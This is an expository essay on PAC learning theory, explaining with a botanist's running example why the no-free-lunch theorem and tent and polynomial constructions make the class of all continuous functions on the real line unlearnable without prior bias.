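# PAC Learning Without Prior Information: Why Continuous Functions on the Real Line Cannot Be Learned Without Bias

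## What learning from examples means in Valiant's framework

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), is a mathematical theory of guessing an unknown rule from examples of it. The values of an unknown function at finitely many inputs guarantee nothing about its values at other inputs, unless one assumes something about the function beforehand. Infinitely many continuous curves run through any finite set of measurements, and at any unmeasured input those curves take every possible value. The nine learning problems below, some impossible and some solvable, show how much one has to assume and how far each assumption reduces the number of examples needed.

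### The terms of the definition

A botanist wants to know at which soil temperatures a certain plant's seeds sprout. If temperature alone determines this, the rule she wants to learn is a yes/no function f, with f(x) = 1 if seeds sprout at temperature x and f(x) = 0 if they do not. An example is a pair (x, f(x)), consisting of a temperature and the correct answer for it. The function f is called the *target function*. It is unknown to her, it labels the examples, and she tries to approximate it.

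She gets her temperatures by testing patches of ground at random. The probability distribution behind them is the *example distribution* D. She does not know D either, and it may have any shape. A *learner* is any rule that takes a finite set of labelled examples and returns a guess h, which must give an answer for every temperature. The *error* of h is the probability that h answers wrongly on a new temperature from the same distribution:

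error(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from D.

A mistake therefore counts in proportion to how often it would come up. A wrong answer at 60 °C adds nothing to the error if the ground never gets that hot.

The botanist must choose two numbers in advance. The *accuracy* ε is the largest error she will tolerate, and the *confidence* δ is the largest probability she will tolerate of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, she wants a method that would, in at least 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study, produce a guess that is right on at least 90 per cent of new temperatures.

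The last ingredient is the *function class* C, the set of functions that she assumes contains the target. For seeds, a reasonable class is the intervals, meaning all rules of the form "yes between some lowest and some highest temperature, no outside". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the modern model, in which the learner knows the class and is promised that it contains the target, but does not know which member the target is. Learning requires some such regularity because, as Servedio notes, no amount of data would help predict the next label if a fresh coin toss decided each one.

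Valiant's framework requires the learned rule to be only approximately correct, because examples may not determine the rule exactly. Suppose the warmest patch where seeds sprouted was at 24 °C and the coolest patch above it where they failed was at 27 °C. The true upper limit lies between the two, and no finite number of patches will determine it exactly. More examples narrow the gap and so reduce the error.

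"Probably" allows for a different problem, bad luck in the sampling. All of the botanist's patches might lie between 15 and 16 °C, and she would learn almost nothing about the limits. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 15* gives the example of a baby who only ever hears the sentence "what a cute baby!" and has no basis for judging any other sentence. A larger sample makes such accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out, so a guarantee needs both ε and δ.

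### One sample size for every target and every distribution

With these terms the definition reads as follows. A class C is *PAC learnable* if there is a learner A such that:

for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is a number m such that, for every target f in C and every example distribution D, the guess that A returns from m or more independent examples has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

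The definition introduces the number m after ε and δ but before f and D, so m can depend on the class and on how demanding the botanist is, but not on the particular target or distribution. This works like a game in which the designer of the learner announces m, and an opponent who has heard it then picks the target and the distribution.

The guarantee is much weaker if the clauses come in the other order, so that for every f and every D there is a large enough number m. A class could satisfy this and still contain one target that takes a hundred examples, another that takes ten thousand, another a million, and so on without end. Some sample size would suffice for each target, but a botanist who does not know which one she faces could never tell when to stop collecting. Several of the later cases depend on this difference.

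Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* relates the PAC requirement to learning curves, which experimenters usually plot as error against sample size for one target and one distribution. The requirement concerns the upper envelope of all such curves, over every target in the class and every distribution. Any single curve lies on or below that envelope, and no experiment measures the whole of it. Applied machine learning researchers have criticised this worst-case emphasis, and Haussler grants that the basic theory predicts learning curves poorly. Negative results are worst-case too: if a class is not PAC learnable, then for some ε and δ no sample size is enough for every target and distribution, though the learner may still do well on many of them.

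Valiant's paper gives an example of a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Someone draws a random sample from an urn holding a very large number of marbles to find out what types the urn contains. If every marble is of a different type, the sample reveals hardly anything about the rest. Suppose instead that the person knows there are only S types. The aim is for the sample to include, with probability above 99 per cent, types that together make up all but 1 per cent of the urn.

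Suppose that after m draws the types not yet seen still account for at least 1 per cent of the marbles. Then each draw had at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a new type, yet fewer than S new types turned up, where S is the total number of types. For large m that is very unlikely. Valiant shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where 1/h is both the fraction one may miss and the probability of failure. For ten types and h = 100 this comes to a little over 2,900 draws. The formula doesn't include the frequencies of the types, so it is enough to know that there are only ten.

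### Valiant's definition and today's

Valiant's definition differs from the one above. His targets were yes/no functions of true-or-false variables, represented as logical expressions. The learner received random examples on which the answer was yes, and could also ask an "oracle" for the yes/no answer on inputs of its own choosing. Its final guess had to belong to the same class as the target, and could miss some positive inputs but could not include any negative ones. Valiant used a single parameter h in place of ε and δ, requiring both the error and the probability of failure to be at most 1/h. He noted that two separate parameters would be more precise, and that other circumstances might call for errors in both directions.

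Above all, he required the learner to finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables, the size of the expression to be learned, and h. Servedio considers this requirement the novelty of the 1984 paper. E. Mark Gold had already proposed a model of learning based on computability theory in 1967, and Vladimir Vapnik had a statistical one. Valiant required both enough data and feasible computation in a single definition. The version that Servedio presents as standard uses random positive and negative examples, complete inputs, and separate parameters ε and δ, and it still accounts explicitly for running time.

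The question here is how many examples a learner needs, and computing time is ignored unless mentioned. A problem can require few examples but a lot of computation. For functions computed by small logical circuits, Aaronson explains that a reasonable number of examples is enough to single out a good guess, but finding a circuit that fits them appears to be so hard that a fast method would break almost all modern cryptography. Ignoring computing time weakens the positive results, since a learner that needs few enough examples may still take too long to run. It strengthens the negative results, because if unlimited computation cannot make up for missing information, a fast program cannot either.

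### Functions with real values

Many unknown functions return a number instead of a yes or a no. The botanist might ask what fraction of the seeds sprouts at each temperature. For such functions the error is the average absolute difference between guess and target:

error(h) = E|h(x) − f(x)|, where x comes from D and E stands for the average over D.

A guess that is off by 0.05 everywhere has the same error as one that is off by 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and exact on the rest. If the guess and the target take only the values 0 and 1, they differ by 1 where they disagree and by 0 where they agree, so the formula reduces to the earlier error. The definition of PAC learnable does not change.

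Real values bring one new difficulty. If the outputs have no upper limit, a class can be unlearnable merely because its functions take enormous values on rare inputs. A hundred examples will miss an input that comes up once in a thousand draws about nine times out of ten. If the guess there is off by a million, that one input adds a thousand to the average error. This does not happen if all functions in the class stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

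### Bias and the problem of induction

Even before anyone chooses a function class, the definition assumes that the examples are drawn independently from D and that the learner is tested on inputs from the same D. Aaronson compares the second assumption to the rule that a quiz should cover only what the class has covered. Servedio illustrates a violation of it with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Independence matters too, because if the botanist took all her readings from one square metre of soil, she would learn little more from a hundred of them than from one. Valiant drew the rather bold conclusion from the restriction to what he called natural inputs that teacher and learner need to agree only on inputs that actually occur, so thought experiments about unnatural cases may be meaningless.

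Drawing the training and test examples from the same distribution is not enough for the learner to generalize to unseen inputs. Suppose the botanist has found sprouting at 12, 15 and 19 °C and none at 5 and 25 °C. The rule "yes at exactly 12, 15 and 19, no everywhere else" fits her data, and so does the rule "yes from 10 to 20", but they give different predictions for 17 °C. To prefer one of them, she needs some basis other than fit. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this *bias* in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense does not mean prejudice or the systematic error that statisticians call by the same name.

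The function class is the most explicit form of bias. Once the botanist allows only intervals, the answer at 17 °C must be yes. Her data still allow any lower limit between 5 and 12 °C, and a learner that always returns the shortest interval containing the positive examples adds a second preference. Haussler treats restriction to a limited set of functions as one form of bias among others, whose strength can be measured with a formula.

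The need for bias has a long history in philosophy. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents his argument as a dilemma. Every such inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. The dilemma also applies to PAC learning. Its theorems are proved by pure reasoning, and they apply to unseen inputs only because they assume this resemblance, through the distribution shared by training and test examples and through the function class. The same article classes such guarantees as partial justifications, which hold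 relative to a model the user must supply. It also presents the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner does well on every target, as versions of Hume's point about pure reasoning.

Some philosophers deny that all inductive inference rests on a single principle of uniformity. They think each inference makes its own assumption about how the future will resemble the past. Function classes fit this view well, because intervals are a sensible assumption about seeds but a poor one about tides.

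### Shattering

*Shattering* is the basic notion for measuring how much we assume when we restrict learning to a class of yes/no functions. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible yes/no labelling of that set.

Three temperatures, say 10, 20 and 30 °C, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings, and intervals produce seven of them. For example, an interval containing only 20 gives no, yes, no; one from 5 to 25 gives yes, yes, no; and one entirely above 30 gives no, no, no. No interval gives yes, no, yes, because an interval that contains 10 and 30 also contains 20. The same is true of any three temperatures, so intervals shatter sets of two points but no set of three. If seeds sprout within an interval of temperatures, a botanist who has seen them sprout at 10 and 30 can therefore conclude that they sprout at 20.

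Suppose the botanist now allows for plants with two separate ranges, so that the class contains all rules with at most two intervals. The labelling yes, no, yes becomes possible, and the class shatters the three temperatures. The examples at 10 and 30 now leave both answers at 20 possible. In any shattered set, the labels of some points put no constraint on the labels of the others. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, and the number of examples needed depends on it. For two ranges it is four, because labelling five points yes, no, yes, no, yes would take three ranges. If she allows any number of ranges, the class shatters every finite set of temperatures.

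## All yes/no labellings: the no-free-lunch theorem

The simplest hopeless case is a class that contains every yes/no function on its inputs. Suppose the botanist receives twenty jars of seeds, each from a different species, and wants to know which species will sprout in her soil. She knows of nothing that connects one species with another. Any jar may be a yes or a no whatever the others are, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible targets, and the class shatters the whole set of jars. The no-free-lunch theorem gives a lower limit on the error of every learner in this position:

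Take any learner A, any finite set of inputs, and any number of examples m up to half the number of inputs. Then there are a target f and an example distribution D such that, with probability at least 1/7, A's guess from m examples has an error of at least 1/8.

In every such case f itself makes no mistakes, so a learner that ignored the examples and always returned f would solve the problem on which A fails. This version of the theorem comes from the 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives its proof in a form that can be checked by Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that verifies logical steps.

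### The proof

Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, presents the short proof in terms of coin tosses. Choose 2m of the inputs and let D give each of them probability 1/(2m). Label each of these inputs by tossing a fair coin, so that all 2²ᵐ labellings are equally likely. Then draw m examples and pass them to A.

The examples cover at most m different inputs, so at least m of the 2m inputs remain unseen. A new test input is therefore unseen with probability at least 1/2.

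On an unseen input, A is wrong with probability exactly 1/2, however it uses the examples. We can pair the labellings so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. Both produce the same examples, so A makes the same guess for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other.

Even if A is right on every input it has seen, its error, averaged over the coin tosses and the samples, is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, so there is at least one labelling f on which A has an expected error of 1/4 or more. Mathematicians call this way of proving that something exists the probabilistic method and often credit it to Paul Erdős.

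One step remains, because the PAC definition concerns the probability of a bad guess and 1/4 is an average over samples. Let p be the probability that A's error on f exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in all others, so

1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

and solving for p gives p ≥ 1/7.

### Ten examples from twenty inputs

The botanist has time for ten trials, and for each she picks one of the twenty jars at random, with repeats allowed. When coin tosses decide the labels, Srebro's *PAC Learning and VC Theory II* gives a lower bound of 1/2 − m/(2N) on the average error, where m is the number of trials and N is the number of inputs. Here the bound is 1/2 − 10/40 = 1/4. The actual average error is about 0.30, because ten draws cover only about eight different jars on average.

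An error above 1/8 means at least three wrong jars out of twenty. The theorem guarantees a labelling on which this happens at least one time in seven, but that bound is very cautious. At least ten jars are unseen, and if the labels are random, each prediction on an unseen jar is a coin toss. Ten tosses give two or fewer errors with probability 56/1,024. Averaged over all labellings, any learner therefore gets three or more jars wrong at least 94 per cent of the time, and some labelling is at least as bad as the average. With a thousand jars and ten trials, Srebro's formula gives 0.495, which is hardly better than guessing.

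The same counting works for functions with more than two values. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). The function can take any of 19 values at each of the other 16 inputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them, so only one in nineteen has f(0) = 0, the value most people would guess.

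A finite set of inputs is still PAC learnable in the strict sense, because a learner can memorise it. By Valiant's urn result from the previous section, with jars in place of types of marble, about 4,900 draws are enough for twenty jars with accuracy and confidence parameters of 0.01. But memorising quickly becomes impractical. If each input consists of thirty yes/no features, there are over a billion inputs, and by the theorem no learner can do well on every target with fewer than about half a billion examples.

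### Infinite sets of inputs

When the set of inputs is infinite, memorising no longer works. For any learner and any sample size m, the opponent can choose 2m inputs, spread the distribution evenly over them and pick the labelling given by the proof. No m is enough when the accuracy parameter is below 1/8 and the confidence parameter is below 1/7, so the class of all yes/no functions on an infinite set is not PAC learnable.

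The proof also works for smaller classes, as long as the class shatters some set of 2m inputs for every m, because the class then contains the labelling the opponent uses. So no class with infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable, including the botanist's class of rules with any number of temperature ranges. The argument also applies to continuous functions, since a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of points with different inputs.

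Sutherland stresses that the bad distribution depends on both m and the learner. There need not be a single distribution on which the learner fails at every sample size. In the proof, D covers only 2m inputs, so a learner that kept drawing from it would eventually see them all. But for that larger sample size, there is another distribution, on a larger set of inputs, on which the learner fails.

### Wolpert's average over all targets

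The theorem above shows that each learner has a bad target. David Wolpert, who credited the name "no free lunch" to Haussler, compared learners over all targets, counting only errors on inputs outside the examples (the *off-training-set error*). *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that for any two learners A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which A has the lower expected error as targets on which B does.

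Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone has tried six of them. The other two kinds have four possible labellings, and every learner picks one. Its choice is right about both kinds under one of the four labellings, right about one kind under two, and wrong about both under one, so every learner's average error is 1/2.

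Wolpert applied the result to cross-validation, a common method that holds back part of the data, tests several learners on it and keeps the one that does best. Averaged over all targets, cross-validation and "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the learner that does worst, do equally well.

The equality depends on how one measures error. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that learners do differ on average if the penalty is the squared difference between guess and target. If a coin toss sets each label to 0 or 1, a learner that always answers 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that answers 0 or 1 has 0.5.

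The main objection is that counting all targets equally is itself a strong assumption. If the inputs are twenty ordered temperatures instead of twenty jars, only 211 of the 1,048,576 labellings are intervals, so a uniform average gives the botanist's whole class of intervals a weight of about 1 in 5,000. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, that a uniform average amounts to assuming a random universe in which learning is impossible. In such a universe, the label of the next unseen input remains fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen, so it is not very informative that all learners do equally badly there.

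Wolpert anticipated this and replied that other weightings of the targets could favour A, but that just as many could favour B. He concluded that anyone who uses a particular learner has to show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this argument takes a uniform average again, over weightings instead of targets. They think Wolpert is the one who has to justify his assumption, and they doubt that it even makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning problems.

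The worst-case theorem does not need any of this. Its proof also uses coin tosses, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. The conclusion holds however unlikely that labelling is, as long as the learner's assumptions don't exclude it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer a weaker claim than Wolpert's, that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. I find their case convincing, but we can't infer from the weaker claim how often such situations arise. Sutherland remarks that the world is not uniformly random and that, in our experience, some function classes work better than others. Whether experience could give a bias to a learner that starts with none is a further question, which arises for computable functions.

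### Justification relative to a class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think there can be reasons to prefer one learner to another even though every learner fails somewhere. They think the opposite conclusion rests on a misleading picture of what a learning method is. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a function class, and the user chooses the class to suit the problem. The method can then be judged by how well it does relative to that class.

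Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. For a finite class C with |C| functions and m examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

√(ln |C| / (2m)),

whatever the example distribution. Take a thousand temperatures and 500 examples. There are 500,501 interval rules on these temperatures, and the formula gives 0.11. For all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings it gives 0.83, which is no use at all, since blind guessing already has an expected error of 0.5. The guarantee thus becomes empty for the class to which the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

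The opposite method picks the function with the most mistakes on the examples, and by the same reasoning its error is close to that of the worst function in the class. So, given the class, there is a good reason to prefer the first method. This does not contradict Wolpert's average, because if coin tosses label a large set of inputs, nearly every function in a small class has an error of about 1/2, and the best and the worst are almost equally bad.

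The guarantee does not determine which class to choose, and the size of a class is no help. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two classes for their 19-value problem, working with remainders after division by 19. One contains the straight lines a₁x + a₀, including f(x) = x, which passes through all three observations and gives f(0) = 0. The other contains the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, one of which also passes through all three observations but gives f(0) = 9. Each class has 361 members, so the same guarantee applies to both, even though the cubics look contrived and Ebtekar and colleagues did choose them to fit.

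Sutherland makes a similar point about the VC dimension. If we reverse the answers of every function in a yes/no class on the same set of inputs, the new class has the same VC dimension, however strange its functions look. The VC dimension measures how varied the functions in a class are, and a class of strange functions can have little variety.

The user can still detect a poor choice of class, though. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, emphasises that for a sufficiently simple class and a large enough sample, the error on the examples is probably close to the true error for every function in the class at once. If no function in the class comes near the target, even the best one will probably make many mistakes on the examples, and the user can try another class. But this provides no rule for finding a good class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that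 the choice of class needs its own justification, which will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and that this leads back to Hume's problem.

### When some inputs are much more common than others

A user may also know something about the example distribution. In the proof, D is spread evenly over 2m inputs, and critics have often pointed out that real data are rarely so even. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, worked out a version of the theorem for uneven distributions. They measure evenness by the *Rényi entropy*. For a distribution that gives input i the probability qᵢ, and for a number α from 0 up to but not including 1, it is

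H = (1/(1 − α)) × ln(Σ qᵢ^α).

The exponential of H is an effective number of inputs. For twenty equally likely jars it is 20, whatever α is. If one jar instead accounts for 81 per cent of the draws and the other nineteen for 1 per cent each, the effective number at α = 1/2 is (0.9 + 19 × 0.1)² = 7.84. Ten draws will almost certainly include the common jar, and a learner that remembers what it has seen and guesses at random on the rest has an expected error of about 0.09, compared with 0.30 when all jars are equally likely.

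In Suzuki and Wang's version, the user knows only that the effective number of inputs is at most 2m. For every learner, some target and distribution within this limit still give an expected error of at least 1/4 after m examples. The proof applies the original theorem to a set of 2m inputs. The total number of inputs no longer matters, so if there are a billion inputs but the effective number is at most 20, the theorem guarantees this error only up to ten examples.

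They also prove that, for any learner that ignores the order of its examples, however large its function class, an amount of data roughly proportional to the effective number brings the error on the examples close to the true error. In their paper, the bias therefore lies in the distribution, and the target is unrestricted.

That doesn't make the class of all functions PAC learnable, since the definition requires a single sample size that works for every distribution. Suzuki and Wang concede that reliably estimating the entropy takes far more data than there are possible data points, so in practice nobody can measure it to explain why a particular large model succeeds.

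## All continuous functions on the real line: why no sample is large enough

Suppose the botanist now measures what fraction of the seeds sprouts at each temperature, and assumes only that this fraction changes without jumps. Her function class contains every continuous function on the real line with values between 0 and 1. The coin-toss argument from the no-free-lunch theorem still works for this class, even though the learner can now guess a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, and even if the learner knows the example distribution.

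### Straight lines between coin tosses

For any learner and any number of examples m, the opponent makes the example distribution uniform on the whole numbers 1, 2, …, 2m and tosses a fair coin at each to decide whether the target is 0 or 1 there. The target is linear between neighbouring points and constant to the left of 1 and to the right of 2m. With m = 3 and the tosses 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the target rises from 0 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2, stays there until x = 3, falls to 0 at x = 4, rises to 1 at x = 5 and falls to 0 at x = 6. Each of the 2²ᵐ possible outcomes gives a continuous function with values between 0 and 1, so the class contains all of them.

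As in the yes/no case, m examples leave at least m of the 2m numbers unseen and reveal nothing about the coins there. If the learner guesses y at an unseen number, its expected miss is

½|y − 0| + ½|y − 1| ≥ ½,

with equality whenever y lies between 0 and 1. A compromise therefore gains nothing. A guess of 0.5 is off by 1/2 every time, and a guess of 0 is off by 1 half the time.

The rest of the proof is the same as for yes/no functions. Some sequence of tosses gives a continuous target on which this learner has an expected error of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The probability bound requires that the error never exceeds 1. We can assume this because replacing any guess below 0 with 0, and any guess above 1 with 1, only reduces the error.

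### Tents under a known distribution

The straight-line construction relies on an unusual distribution that puts all its probability on the whole numbers. Suppose instead that the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the learner knows this.

We cut the interval into N cells of equal width. In each cell, we toss a coin to choose whether the target is zero or a tent that rises linearly from 0 at the left edge to 1 in the middle and falls linearly back to 0 at the right edge. Every piece is 0 at its edges, so the pieces join into a continuous function.

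Consider a cell that contains no example, and a point x in it where a tent would have height T(x). The target there is T(x) or 0 with equal probability, and any guess y has an expected miss of

½|y − T(x)| + ½|y| ≥ T(x)/2.

The average height of a tent over its cell is 1/2, so the expected miss, averaged over the cell, is at least 1/4. The m examples fall into at most m cells, and the others make up at least a fraction 1 − m/N of the interval. Therefore

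expected error ≥ ¼ (1 − m/N).

The opponent chooses N knowing m. For m = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the bound is ¼ × 0.99 = 0.2475. A learner that ignores the data and always answers 0 has an average error of 1/4, because it is exactly right in the cells without a tent and off by 1/2 on average in the others. A thousand examples can reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.2475 at best. Even this small gain requires a learner that knows the positions of the cells and the shape of the tents, and lacks only the results of the coin tosses.

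Unlucky samples explain almost none of this error. The error is a weighted sum over about 99,000 independent tosses, each with a tiny weight, so its standard deviation is below 0.001. With these numbers, every learner has an error above 0.24 on nearly all targets and samples.

### The exact result

The straight-line construction proves that, for every learner and every m, some continuous target with values between 0 and 1 and some example distribution make the error after m examples exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For an accuracy ε below 1/8 and a confidence δ below 1/7, no sample size fixed in advance works for all targets, so the class is not PAC learnable. The tent construction shows that the difficulty remains even when the learner knows the distribution.

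As with yes/no functions, the bad target depends on m, and neither construction implies that functions met in practice look like rows of random tents. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) calls the unattainable goal "uniform universal" learnability. "Uniform" means that the guarantee holds for all distributions at once, and "universal" means that the choice of function class introduces no bias. According to the same paper, the impossibility holds for convex measures of error in general, not only the absolute difference, as long as at least two learning problems have different solutions.

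### How close is close?

A function f is continuous at x if for every tolerance η there is a distance d such that inputs within d of x have outputs within η of f(x). So close inputs have close outputs, but the definition does not fix how close the inputs have to be. In a row of 100,000 tents, the slopes reach 200,000. Two inputs may have to lie within half a millionth of each other to keep their outputs within 0.1, but a thousand random examples leave gaps of about a thousandth.

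For each continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 and each η > 0, there is a distance d such that any two inputs within d of each other have outputs within η of each other. No single d works for all functions in the class. The order of choice matters in the same way in the definition of PAC learning, where the sample size must be fixed before the target is chosen.

The botanist may have found that 80 per cent of the seeds sprout at 12.0 °C and again at 12.1 °C. A continuous function can match both results and still be zero at 12.05 °C. She would rightly call this absurd, but she would be relying on knowledge about seeds that she has not built into her function class.

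Continuity is still a bias. It rules out, for example, the function that is 1 at every fraction and 0 at every other number. For yes/no functions on the real line it is a very strong bias, because a continuous function that takes only the values 0 and 1 must be constant. That leaves two possible functions, and one example is enough to identify the target. If intermediate values are allowed, a continuous function can go from 0 to 1 between any two inputs. Continuity then still excludes many functions, but some continuous function fits any finite table of inputs and outputs, which is all a learner ever receives.

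### Derivatives of every order, and polynomials

Tents have corners, so one might hope to exclude them by requiring the target to be differentiable. Replace each tent by the bump

b(u) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − u²)) for u between −1 and 1, and b(u) = 0 elsewhere,

where u runs from −1 to 1 across the cell. The bump has height 1 in the middle, and at the edges it flattens out so completely that all its derivatives are 0 there. A row of such bumps has derivatives of every order. The average height of a bump is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a tent, so the lower bound rises to about 0.30 × (1 − m/N). With a thousand examples and 100,000 cells it is 0.299. The smooth targets are slightly harder than the tents, because differentiability requires the derivatives to exist and puts no limit on their size.

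*Analytic* functions, which equal a power series near every point (polynomials and sine waves, for example), cannot be bumps. *New lower bounds for the integration of periodic functions* (2023) notes that the only analytic function that vanishes outside a bounded interval is zero. A polynomial that is zero throughout one cell is zero everywhere, so no polynomial can be a row of tents with gaps between them.

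Polynomials of unlimited degree are unlearnable for a different reason, which is that they can pass through any finite set of points. For labels y₁, …, y₂ₘ at the whole numbers from 1 to 2m, the polynomial

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ × Πⱼ≠ᵢ (x − j)/(i − j)

has the required values, since the product for i equals 1 at x = i and 0 at the other whole numbers. Its degree is at most 2m − 1. It can replace the broken line in the straight-line construction, and the expected error is again at least 1/4. Between the whole numbers this polynomial may swing far above 1 or below 0, but the example distribution gives those inputs no weight.

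Requiring the polynomial to stay between 0 and 1 over the whole range of inputs does not help either. The opponent can use the labels 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 0 and 1. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as one likes. The opponent can therefore take a polynomial very close to the broken line and use the formula above to add a tiny correction that makes it exact at the whole numbers. The expected error is then at least 1/8.

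Prior knowledge helps a learner by ruling out functions. In *On Learning Sets and Functions*, Natarajan (1989) gives the example of someone who knows that the unknown function is a polynomial of degree 10 and can therefore ignore polynomials of degree 20 and trigonometric functions. Eleven examples at different inputs then determine the function completely. If the degree is unlimited, any value at a new input remains possible after any number of examples.

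### Outputs without an upper limit

The targets in both constructions stay between 0 and 1, so the failure doesn't depend on large values. Without that limit, the error can be arbitrarily large, because tents of height B give a lower bound of (B/4)(1 − m/N) and the opponent can choose any B. For targets between 0 and 1, a learner that always answers 1/2 never has an error above 1/2.

Unlimited outputs are enough to make even a very simple class unlearnable. One such class is the straight lines through the origin, f(x) = ax, where a single example at any input other than 0 reveals a exactly. For a sample of m examples, with m at least 2, the opponent gives the input 1 probability 1/m and the input 0 the rest. With probability at least 1/4, all m examples are at 0, where every line has the value 0, so the learner learns nothing about a. Its guess at the input 1 is then off by at least m for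 either a = m or a = −m. Since that input has probability 1/m, the error is at least 1 however large m is.

### Natarajan's theorem about functions on the reals

Natarajan was among the first to ask which classes of functions on the real numbers are learnable in Valiant's sense. He started by observing that a learner with no prior knowledge can infer nothing about objects it has not seen, while one that knows the target is one of two functions needs only one well-chosen example.

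Natarajan extended the idea of shattering from yes/no functions to functions with any values. In his definition, a class shatters a set S if there are two functions f and g that differ at every point of S, and if for every way of dividing S into two parts the class contains a function that agrees with f on one part and with g on the other. Continuous functions shatter every finite set of real numbers in this sense. If f is 0 everywhere and g is 1 everywhere, then for any division of the set, joining the required values with straight lines gives the continuous function needed. Natarajan proved that a class of functions on the reals can be learned from finitely many examples only if there is a bound on the size of the sets it shatters, so the class of all continuous functions cannot be learned from finitely many examples.

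His notion of error, the probability that the guess differs at all from the target, was stricter than the one used here. Under his definition, a guess that is off by a millionth everywhere has an error of 1. He conceded that this made the result largely of technical interest, since practical computations have finite precision. The bound of 1/4 on the average difference is more informative, because it rules out even rough approximations. When outputs are unbounded, however, his measure can be more lenient. Lines through the origin are learnable under it, because a wrong value at a rare input adds only that input's probability to the error, however large the mistake.

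Natarajan could not show that his condition was also sufficient. He had published an exact criterion with Prasad Tadepalli in 1988, but the proof was incorrect. His technical report *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) illustrates the difficulty with a class of functions on the whole numbers. For each whole number a, the function fₐ has the value a at x if the x-th binary digit of a is 1, and the value 0 otherwise. On any finite set of inputs, these functions produce every possible pattern of zero and non-zero values. The class is nevertheless easy to learn. Any non-zero label equals a and so identifies the target, and if a large sample contains only zeros, the zero function is probably a good guess.

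*Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar class with values between 0 and 1, which goes back to a 1994 paper by Peter Bartlett and others. Each function is high or low on each of d regions, in any combination, and the finer digits of every value encode all d choices. So one example identifies the target, however large d is.

Both classes are extremely varied, yet learnable. An impossibility proof must therefore ensure that a label gives no information about the target at other inputs. The coin tosses achieve this because each label in the two constructions depends on a single toss.

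In 1997, Hans Simon extended Natarajan's condition to the average absolute difference. According to Attias and colleagues, he proved that a class with values between 0 and 1 is PAC learnable only if, for every margin, there is a bound on the size of the sets it shatters with two functions that differ by at least that margin at every point. The constants 0 and 1 differ by the largest possible margin, so the class of all continuous functions does not meet this condition either. The abstract of his *Bounds on the number of examples needed for learning functions* describes the method as finding a "hard binary-valued subproblem" inside every nontrivial function class. The broken lines and the tents are subproblems of this kind.

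Noise in the labels would destroy a code in their finer digits, so a different measure, the *fat-shattering dimension*, then decides which classes are learnable. It is the largest number of inputs at which the functions of a class can lie above or below chosen reference values in every combination, always by at least a margin γ. *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression* (2026) credits the result for noisy labels to Bartlett and his co-authors. In 2023, more than three decades after Natarajan's theorem, Attias and colleagues found a dimension that decides which classes are learnable from exact labels. Natarajan (1999), in *On Learning Functions from Noise-Free and Noisy Samples via Occam's Razor*, showed that a class on the reals is learnable, even with large random noise, if some algorithm can always fit the samples closely with a compact description.

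### Smooth data

One objection to the tents is that real measurements are smooth. This usually means that the quantity does not change too fast, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of derivatives and requires a numerical limit on the slope. If no slope can exceed 1, a tent in a cell of width 1/100,000 can be at most 0.000005 high, so missing it adds almost nothing to a learner's error.

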